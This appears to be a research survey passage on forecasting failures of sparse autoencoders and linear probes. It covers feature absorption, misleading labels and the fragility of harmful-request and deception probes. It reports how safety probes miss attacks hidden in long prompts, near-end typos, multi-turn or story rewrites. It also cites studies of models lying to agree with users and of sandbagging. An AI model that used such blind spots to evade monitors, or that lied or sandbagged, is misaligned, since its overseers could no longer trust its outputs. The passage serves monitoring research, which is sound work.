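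Predictable errors can also help researchers design better SAEs. Engels and colleagues propose adding a small dense component to capture directions that sparse latents handle badly. *Tokenized SAEs* went further and built a related correction into the SAE.

### Rare tokens and unfamiliar text

*Tokenized SAEs* found the clearest link between frequency and reconstruction error for single tokens, in layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 small. The link was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because even a rare pair often consists of common tokens.

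The likely cause is that some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others in the training data. Training minimises the average error, and latents that reconstruct common sequences reduce it most. The paper estimates that 35% to 45% of the latents in these SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar bias on artificial data, where SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

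The correction in *Tokenized SAEs* is a lookup table with one learned vector L for each token t in the vocabulary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ + L(t)

The table supplies a typical activation for the token, so the latents only have to describe how the context changes it. In GPT-2 small, this gave equally accurate reconstructions with about 25% fewer active latents. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, inserting reconstructions at layer 12 raised the model's loss by 7.6% with an ordinary SAE and 4.5% with the table added. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. The Pythia SAEs were trained only briefly, and these averages don't show how much reconstruction improved for rare tokens.

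Text that differs from the training data can also be harder for an SAE to reconstruct. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model and its SAEs on simple children's stories without typos. They then changed single characters in a growing share of the words. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more latents were active at layer 6 than on the clean text. Reconstruction error often rose too.

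They combined the two effects in what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the training data, fᵢ is the strength of latent i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. A latent active on half the examples adds nothing to the score, while one active on 1% adds about 4.6 per unit of strength. The average score rose about 8%, from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had typos. Because the score also includes the latents' contributions, this rise does not show how much the reconstruction error alone increased.

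The score had almost no correlation (below 0.09 in absolute value) with two standard measures of unfamiliarity, the entropy of the model's predictions and the distance of an activation from typical ones. A standard detector of unusual text therefore may not find the inputs that an SAE has trouble with.

The results on the number of active latents apply only to SAEs in which that number can vary. Suresh and colleagues excluded designs that fix it for each token or each batch. When the number is fixed for each token, unfamiliar text can't activate more latents, so its effect would have to appear as a larger reconstruction error or an unusual choice of latents.

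### Large activations that hide errors

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found that standard SAEs also poorly reconstruct the tokens with the longest activation vectors, even when their average scores look good. Many latents responded to the vector's length instead of its direction. Only a limited number of latents could be active at once, and on long vectors most of them were these length-sensitive ones, which left few to represent the content.

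Average reconstruction scores can miss serious failures because a few very large values dominate the scores. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation (1000, 1) as (1000, 0). The squared error is only about a millionth of the activation's squared length, but the SAE has lost everything in the second entry. This is a serious failure if the first entry is nearly the same for many inputs and the second distinguishes between them.

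Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found real cases of this. In several language models, most of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, because a few entries are enormous at certain positions. Let w be that direction's share of the variance. When an SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is

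unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For GPT-2, w is about 0.97 and about 0.4% of the total variance is unexplained. Dividing 0.4% by 1 − w, or 0.03, gives an unexplained share of about 13% outside the dominant direction. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

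The way failure is measured can introduce this problem into a forecast. If an analyst defines failure as a large error relative to the length of the activation, very large activations will nearly always count as successes. The forecast may then be accurate mainly because it recognises these activations. Measuring the error after removing the dominant direction would avoid this.

Dropping the first token of each text is simpler but works only for some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained at 99.7%. The problem probably affects the results of Engels and colleagues less, because they dropped the first 200 positions and relied mainly on the Gemma models, where Delisle and Tan found shares of 70% to 78%.

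### Errors of equal size with unequal effects

Even an accurate measurement of the error is not enough to predict how much the reconstruction would change the model's behaviour. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. This suggested that SAE errors fall in directions that have an unusually large effect on the model's predictions.

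Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result on about two million tokens but questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A random change therefore falls mostly in directions the model rarely uses. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that changes towards activations the model has produced itself affect the model more than random changes do.

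Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried a more realistic baseline, moving an activation x towards another activation x₁. This change has direction x₁ − x, so it also removes part of x, which disturbs the model by itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, x₁ − x₂. Compared with this baseline, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful on average, and at layer 6 the two had nearly the same effect.

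Engels and colleagues say Gurnee's effect disappeared under the new baseline. This slightly overstates the result, because Lee and Heimersheim still found considerable differences between layers and mostly compared averages. The revised result means that an SAE error typically disturbs the model about as much as a realistic change of the same size, which doesn't make the errors harmless.

An analyst who cares about the model's behaviour should therefore forecast the change in its output instead of the length of the error vector. The actual change is still easy to measure, since it takes one extra run of the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation.

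On some tasks, the error also seems to contain information that the model needs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined how Gemma 2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing the SAE error at certain layers with the error from a prompt of the opposite grammatical number pushed the model towards the other verb form.

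In a related result, restoring the errors also restored later features that the model uses for the task. A commenter on the post asked whether the linear or the nonlinear error was responsible. If it was the nonlinear error, restoring it might help only by returning the activation to its normal range. One of the authors replied that this would not easily explain why errors from another prompt favour the other verb. Patching the linear and nonlinear errors separately would test the two explanations.

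## Sparse autoencoders: good reconstructions with misleading features

An SAE's active latents can misdescribe an input even when the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly, because different sets of latents can add up to the same activation. Training favours sets with few active latents, whether or not the labels people later give those latents are accurate on every input.

### How a general latent develops gaps

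Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by orthogonal unit vectors g and s, respectively. Every input with s also has g, because "short" starts with S, but many inputs have g alone. The obvious dictionary has one latent per direction, so both latents are active on "short", whose activation is g + s.

A sparser dictionary changes the direction of the "short" latent to g + s and keeps the "starts with S" latent inactive whenever s is present. The "short" latent now reconstructs g + s by itself, so "short" needs one active latent instead of two. On "snake", the "starts with S" latent still reconstructs g. Every reconstruction is exact, but anyone who relies on the "starts with S" latent will conclude that "short" does not start with S.

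Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and proved that it pays at every step. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The strengths of the general and specific latents are

f_g = ReLU((g − δs) · x)  and  f_s = ReLU(s · x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Their directions are g and s + δg. When x = g + s, the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

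(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

The δ cancels, so the error stays at zero. Many SAEs penalise the total strength, which is 2 − δ on these inputs and does not change on the others. Training therefore favours full absorption.

In the proof, the specific latent's direction can grow longer, but many SAEs fix every direction at length 1. With fixed lengths, the saving is smaller but doesn't disappear, because full absorption still lowers the total strength on "short" from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

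Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial activations with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, and it was often partial when the general feature's strength varied. In one example, the general feature was present at strength 1.00 alongside the specific one, but its latent had a strength of only 0.22. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, its latent was inactive.

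### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by training a probe for each first letter on Gemma 2 2B's activations for single-token words. They compared each probe with the SAE latent that matched it best. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. They caught more words in SAEs with many active latents per token, but also gave more false alarms.

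Latent 6510 at layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active. Latent 1085 was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching off latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it.

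They define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. A word counts as absorbed if none of the letter's own latents are active and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, affects the answer far more than any other. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and it varied widely between letters. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate probably understates the problem, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general direction.

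### Forecasting the gaps

Absorption leaves no trace in the reconstruction error, so forecasts of that error can't find it. A probe for the general concept can. If p is the probe's direction, the share of the concept that latent i supplies on an input is

share of latent i = fᵢ (dᵢ · p) / (x · p)

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts an input as fully absorbed when the concept's main latents are inactive and the largest other contributor supplies at least 40%. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a similar benchmark that replaces the original switching-off test. The replacement also allows measurements in late layers, whereas the original test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because the model has by then moved the letter information to another token.

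An analyst can use these shares to diagnose a gap after running the SAE. To forecast gaps, the analyst can compare the probe with every decoder direction in advance and list the latents, other than the main ones, that point partly along it. Failures are likely on texts that activate these latents, such as variants of "short". On a single input, the warning sign is that a listed latent is active alongside the main ones.

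Chanin and colleagues did not measure how well such a list predicts gaps on new words. Most of the absorbing latents they found had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, typically have cosines of about 0.02 in absolute value. With 16,000 latents or more, a list made with a cut-off of 0.05 would certainly include some unrelated ones.

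Chanin and colleagues also suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, which needs no probe. In the example above, full absorption gives the general latent an encoder direction of g − s and a decoder direction of g, with a cosine of 0.71. But *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and lower still for Llama 3.1 8B, so a mismatch of that size is too common to indicate absorption.

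Comparing pairs of latents should be more specific. In the example, the two decoder directions overlap by δ, but the general latent's encoder has no overlap with the specific latent's decoder direction. The specific latent adds g to the reconstruction, and the general latent does not respond to it. The pattern would be less clean in real dictionaries, which contain thousands of overlapping directions.

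A probe also needs labelled examples of the general concept, so this method can't find gaps in concepts that nobody has thought to test. An analyst who only wants to detect the concept is better off using the probe, which was the better detector in the first-letter experiments. The forecast is more useful to someone who needs the latents themselves, for example to trace how the model uses a concept.

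Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a general latent replaces several specific ones and their details disappear. Suppose k specific concepts are present, each adding a detail of size α, and each active latent carries a penalty λ. Using only the general latent adds α²k to the squared error and saves k − 1 active latents, so it is cheaper when

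λ > α²k / (k − 1)

In SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, the structure of the decoder directions followed the predicted ordering across new word families, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. This forecasts which families are at risk. An earlier test on individual prompts mostly reflected family size.

### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents the main remedy for absorption, the Matryoshka SAE. It trains nested dictionaries together, and each must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. The smallest dictionary has no room for a latent specific to the word "short", so its general latents have to fire on every word they apply to, including "short".

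Matryoshka SAEs address absorption, which is easy to see in SAEs for a model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones, but their reconstructions were slightly worse and they took somewhat longer to train. An analyst who chose between the two designs by reconstruction error alone would therefore pick the one with more absorption.

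Using a smaller dictionary is a less attractive solution because correlated features cause a separate fault in narrow SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (2025), later work by Chanin's group, describes this fault.

Even without absorption, latents can become inactive when a description gets more specific. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on the noun in phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone. The trend was similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause.

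Many of the lost latents had been active on the noun in earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of these had values close to zero before the SAE applied its cut-off, and few had strongly negative values. This suggests that weakly active latents are the most likely to disappear after a small change in wording, though Bolik and colleagues did not test this directly.

### Labels that fit only strong activations

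People and language models usually label a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a latent that activates most strongly on texts about nuclear weapons and more weakly on one about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another latent activates weakly on "shuttle" outside any discussion of space and on "Enterprise" as the name of an aircraft carrier.

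Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how recognisable a latent's examples are at different activation strengths. They divided each latent's activations into ten strength bands, showed a judge four texts from one band and one text that did not activate the latent, and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, the human judges (the researchers themselves) were right 65% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest bands. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest band than in the weakest.

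An analyst can therefore use activation strength to predict failure on a single input, if they compare it with the latent's own usual range. The prediction is better when they also consider the latent's overall score, because the most recognisable latents stayed above 75% accuracy even in their weakest bands. However, the test didn't use written labels, and a label based on the strongest texts could fail more often on weak ones than these figures suggest.

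In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different band. When that text came from the weakest band and the other four from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. If most latents only marked whether a single concept was present, the texts would look alike and the model would do no better than guessing.

Weak activations are less reliable partly because directions overlap. If a latent's encoder direction has a cosine of 0.1 with an unrelated concept's direction, that concept adds 0.5 to the latent's input when present at strength 5. A weak instance of the latent's own concept would add the same amount. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that SAEs trained on artificial data became worse at detecting features when strengths varied widely, probably because they could not separate weak instances from interference.

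*Tokenized SAEs* recommends ignoring activations below a minimum strength. This removes false alarms but adds misses, and partial absorption makes some of those misses serious. In the artificial example above, a cut-off of 0.3 would have hidden the general latent, which had a strength of only 0.22 although its concept was fully present. An analyst should therefore treat a weak activation as uncertain, and can check whether a more specific latent is supplying the rest of the concept.

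A latent's label can also be wrong at every activation strength. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five latents with coffee-related labels on five groups of ten words, each group chosen to fit one label. The latents were generally active on all five groups, and not clearly more active on the group that fit their own label.

A simple way to improve labels is to write them from examples with a wider range of activation strengths. *DECODE* (2026) takes five texts from each of four strength bands, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten of the strongest texts with five from each quarter of the range. The label will probably be vaguer, since it has to cover the weak examples too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a check that needs no human labelling. A language model writes some texts that should activate the latent according to its label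 and some that should not, and the analyst compares how strongly the two sets activate it.

### Labels that depend on the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. It studied single neurons in BERT's final layer, using sentences from four datasets. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 activated most strongly on those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out documents or walkie-talkies.

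Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the neurons they examined. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the datasets occupying different regions of BERT's activation space, where nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences that score highest along any direction therefore concern different topics in each dataset. A linear classifier could use the activations to tell most of the datasets apart. An analyst could train a similar classifier to recognise the data used to label a direction, and treat the label as doubtful on inputs that look different.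 The study did not measure how accurately this would predict failure on a single input.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for SAE latents that show whether a question is answerable. Their performance varied greatly across datasets other than the original. Combining more latents improved results on the original dataset but did not beat the best single latent on the others.

Some apparent dependence on the dataset is sampling noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found this for automatic label scores. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. For two common scores, which test whether a label predicts how strongly a latent activates or whether it activates at all, reliability across four text collections was only 0.03 to 0.41. It was no better, at −0.05 to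 0.18, when they drew new examples from the same collection. A label that seems to fail on new data may have scored well on the old data by luck, so the analyst should first repeat the test with fresh examples from the old source.

A quick precaution is to count the sources of a latent's top examples, as *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does for neurons. If they all come from one source, the latent's label may describe that source. This problem is likely with reasoning transcripts, because "wait" often marks a change of plan in them. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a latent that is active on "wait" both in reasoning transcripts and in ordinary sentences. In the same paper, standard SAEs detected less than 5% of changes of plan after such cue words were removed.

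To fix this, they train SAEs on the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, which raised detection to 66%. But because one list of latents describes the whole passage, it is harder to tell where in the passage a feature occurs.

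## Probes: forecasting wrong verdicts

Detecting a probe's error, unlike measuring an SAE's reconstruction error, requires the correct label, so forecasting which verdicts are likely to be wrong could greatly reduce the labelling needed. Probes make far more mistakes on some kinds of input than on others. Analysts can recognise several of these error-prone kinds in advance, but identifying individual wrong verdicts is much harder.

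### Long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, because storing activations for up to a million tokens per prompt takes so much memory. They made the long test prompts by placing requests before, after or between large code repositories. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

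| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

Averaging explains the misses. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 3, and each token of ordinary code scores −0.1. The request alone has an average score of 3. Adding 10,000 tokens of code lowers the average to (300 − 1,000)/10,100, or about −0.07, so a probe with a threshold of zero classifies the prompt as harmless. An analyst could predict this failure from the formula and the prompt's length, without any labelled long prompts.

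A probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One version of this design flagged 82% of the long benign prompts. Taking the highest average over a short window is a compromise between dilution and false alarms. Training on long prompts also worked. The resulting probe missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

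The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. An analyst therefore has to redo the list of failure regions when the probe design changes.

### Typos near the end

Many probes use the activation at a single position, usually the last token of the user's message. David and colleagues found that this makes them sensitive to small typing errors. When they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, the activation at that token rotated by 43° to 56° on average in three open models. By comparison, the final activations of two unrelated prompts in Llama-3.1-8B differ by only about 35°. The disturbance fell to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

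A typo ten tokens before the end rotated the final activation by 4.7°, while replacing a closing question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4°. The risk to a last-token probe should therefore depend on where the error is.

To measure the effect on verdicts, David and colleagues made about three small changes per prompt, mostly near the end. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts. The share of malicious prompts it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, but its AUROC barely reflected this drop, falling only from 0.998 to 0.993.

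Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point on the same prompts. But when every second word had a typo, one of these probes, a small neural network that averaged over the message, lost 17 points, compared with 7 for the last-token probe.

Because the effect faded quickly, David and colleagues added a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retrained the probe on the activation at its end. This cut the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Retraining the original probe on prompts with typos left a loss of 3.7 points.

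### Phrasing and trigger words

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a probe's mistakes can depend on how its training examples were worded. The paper's probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources. But probes trained on ordinary instructions and one of two sets of harmful questions caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections. They were right on 79% to 95% of a new set of benign prompts, so they failed mainly by missing harmful requests.

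A probe that guessed at random would catch about half the harmful requests, so a result near zero indicates that the probe learned a misleading pattern. A likely explanation is that the harmful training examples were mostly questions, while the benign training examples and the new harmful requests were mostly instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of phrasing more directly by having GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts gave the correct verdict on only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts to remove the original structure, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%.

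Vocabulary also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. Tsatsos found lower rates, 29% to 42%, with probes trained on data that included many such requests, though the models and prompts also differed.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the training sources, so the probes could do well there without learning anything deeper. These results therefore don't show that the models lack a representation of harm, but they do suggest a way to forecast failures before collecting new data. An analyst can look for superficial features that separate the two classes in the training set, such as question marks or words like "kill". The probe is likely to fail on inputs where such a feature points to the wrong label.

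### Some reasoning failures look more correct than others

Another common kind of probe predicts whether a model's own answer is correct. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied such probes on hard maths problems, using the 4B and 8B versions of the open reasoning model Qwen3. For each wrong solution, they restarted the model from many points along its reasoning, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the correct answer. This separated three kinds of failure:

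- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeded, even from the start.
- In a single-step failure, the model could still succeed until one particular step, and almost never afterwards.
- In a near miss, the model could still succeed from every point tested.

The probe for the 8B model rated 81% of single-step failures as probably correct, compared with 47% of near misses. The rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of the rate for single-step failures. After Subhnil and colleagues controlled for solution length, problem difficulty and two other factors, the gap between single-step failures and near misses was 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model, but only 3.7 for the 4B model.

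The probe was nevertheless well calibrated, because most solutions were correct. If a probe gives 100 solutions a 0.8 probability of being correct and 80 of them are, it is perfectly calibrated, yet all 20 wrong solutions pass a cut-off of 0.5. Good calibration over a whole dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch many of the wrong answers.

This failure region is hard to use in a forecast because sorting solutions into the three kinds takes many restarts and a known correct answer. The region also depends on how the probe was trained. In a random pair of one single-step failure and one near miss, the first probe gave the single-step failure the higher score 76% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations with success rates from the restarts, did so 40% of the time.

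### Predicting performance on a new source

An analyst who knows that a probe will face unfamiliar data still cannot tell how badly it will do. The table shows the share of correct verdicts, at a fixed threshold, for two of the designs that David and colleagues tested on held-out datasets.

| Held-out dataset | Last-token linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (benign instructions) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
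| OpenOrca (benign reasoning tasks) | 60.9% | 96.2% |
| xLAM (benign tool use) | 7.3% | 99.5% |
| APIGen-MT (benign tool use over several turns) | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| InjecAgent (attacks hidden in tool outputs) | 100.0% | 56.1% |

Both probes flagged nearly every conversation in APIGen-MT. The design made a very large difference on xLAM and InjecAgent, but in opposite directions. Across all 29 datasets, results varied much more with the dataset than with the design.

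A probe can still detect errors when the data changes slightly. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model attaches information in its prompt to the wrong item, then tested it, without retraining, on new vocabulary, new filler text and a new amount of interfering material. The probe beat the model's own confidence under each change on all six models, by 0.10 on average. When two changes occurred together, it did so on five of the six.

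To predict how well a probe will transfer, a researcher could compare its weights, w_A, with the weights w_B of a reference probe trained on the new source. The usual comparison is plain cosine similarity. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, instead used a version weighted by the covariance of the new data, known as Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

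Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the new data, and the square roots are the standard deviations of those scores, so the expression is the ordinary correlation between them.

Plain cosine can be misleading because it gives full weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose activations have two unrelated entries, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their plain cosine is −0.98, so they look like opposites. But the second entry is nearly constant, so it barely affects how either probe ranks inputs. The weighted cosine is (4 − 0.01)/(4 + 0.01), or about 0.995, and the two probes rank inputs in nearly the same order.

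Real activations are an extreme case of this. The Llama 3.3 70B activations that Ying and colleagues used have 8,192 entries each, but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100 directions. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several datasets of true and false statements or honest and dishonest answers, then tested each probe on the other datasets. A linear fit on the weighted cosine predicted the AUROC in these tests with an R-squared of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R-squared ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the weighted cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the plain one.

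Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found the same pattern in other models, layers and concepts, and proved why it occurs. Their proof assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the probe's scores follow a bell curve within each class. Let d be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the spread within a class. Then

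AUROC = Φ(d / √2)  and  correlation of score with label = d / √(d² + 4)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the reference is the best possible linear probe, the weighted cosine equals the tested probe's correlation with the label divided by the reference's. For a reference with d = 4, this gives:

| Tested probe's d | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
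| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.998 |

Both quantities rise quickly and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. But the line depends on the reference. If the best linear probe on a source has a d of only 1, a weighted cosine of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. The fit on real data was probably better because probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs above 0.95.

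The weighted cosine has a serious drawback as a forecast, because its reference probe needs labelled examples from the new source, and anyone who has those can measure the first probe's AUROC directly. The cosine is more useful for explaining why a probe did or didn't transfer.

A weaker version needs no labels. An analyst with two probes for the same property can run both on the new data and correlate their scores. If the correlation is close to zero, at least one of the probes must be inaccurate on that data. A high correlation is less informative, since both probes could be using the same shortcut.

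### Tests that give the model a reason to lie

Researchers often train probes for dishonesty on statements they write or generate, because the labels are easy to get. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well between five kinds of these statements, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. They also did well on most existing tests in which the model lies to achieve a goal. But they did little better than guessing when the model changed its answer to agree with the user.

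To create such cases, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions. They then repeated each question with a short biography describing the user as an expert in the field who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's, which Llama 3.3 70B did about 8.5% of the time. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on these responses. Some of these responses may not be lies, since a model might reasonably change its answer when an expert disagrees.

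A small test set of this kind can give an early warning, because the analyst gets labels by comparing two answers instead of waiting for lies to turn up in real use. A probe that misses this kind of lie may still catch others, since the same probes did well on most of the tests where the model lied to achieve a goal.

A probe's performance on one test set can be a poor guide to its performance on another. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on deceptive role-play by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other sets of the model's own responses. The AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two sets about insider trading, and 0.61 on a set about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

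The information needed to detect the lies was available in both studies. A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets together did well on each one. But further training of the model can make transfer harder. Probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on the changed answers in the 70B model before it was trained as a chatbot, and 0.62 afterwards.

### Choosing directions that transfer

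If the activations contain the right information, a probe might transfer better when it can use only some directions. Yoo and Skapars tested this with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They searched the first 100 components of the role-play data for small subsets on which a role-play probe would transfer.

The first search used labels from the new datasets, repeatedly adding whichever component improved the AUROC most, and needed only 8 to 15 components. On held-out examples, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.61 to about 0.83 on sandbagging. Although the probe's weights still came only from role-play data, it did nearly as well as probes trained on the new datasets.

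Identifying these components in advance was hard. Choosing those with the most variance worked only on the easiest dataset. Choosing those with the largest weights in the original probe did no better than using the full activations, which suggests that the probe relied most on directions specific to role-play. Even choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the new data did worse than guessing on sandbagging.

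A language model could identify some of the components that were useful in other settings. For each component, it received the eight role-play examples at each extreme, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely that difference was to matter elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars ran this twice and kept the 19 components that received the highest rating the model gave in each run. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on the harder insider-trading set, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging.

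The ratings count as a forecast because they used no data from the new sources. They predict which directions will transfer, but not how accurate the resulting probe will be. The experiment covered only one model and one source of training data.

### Why a probe can be confident far from its data

The simplest way to predict whether a probe's verdict is wrong is to check how close its score is to the threshold. This works reasonably well on familiar inputs. For example, Kramár and colleagues passed the roughly 8% of prompts with intermediate scores to a language model. The combined system made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

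A high score on an unfamiliar input can mean the opposite of what it seems to. Suppose an activation has two entries. In the training data, the first is about 2 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones. The second is about 0.1 and −0.1, perhaps because the harmful prompts all came from one website.

Many researchers rescale every entry to the same spread before fitting a probe. After rescaling, both entries look equally informative, so the probe gives them equal weight:

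score = x₁/2 + x₂/0.1

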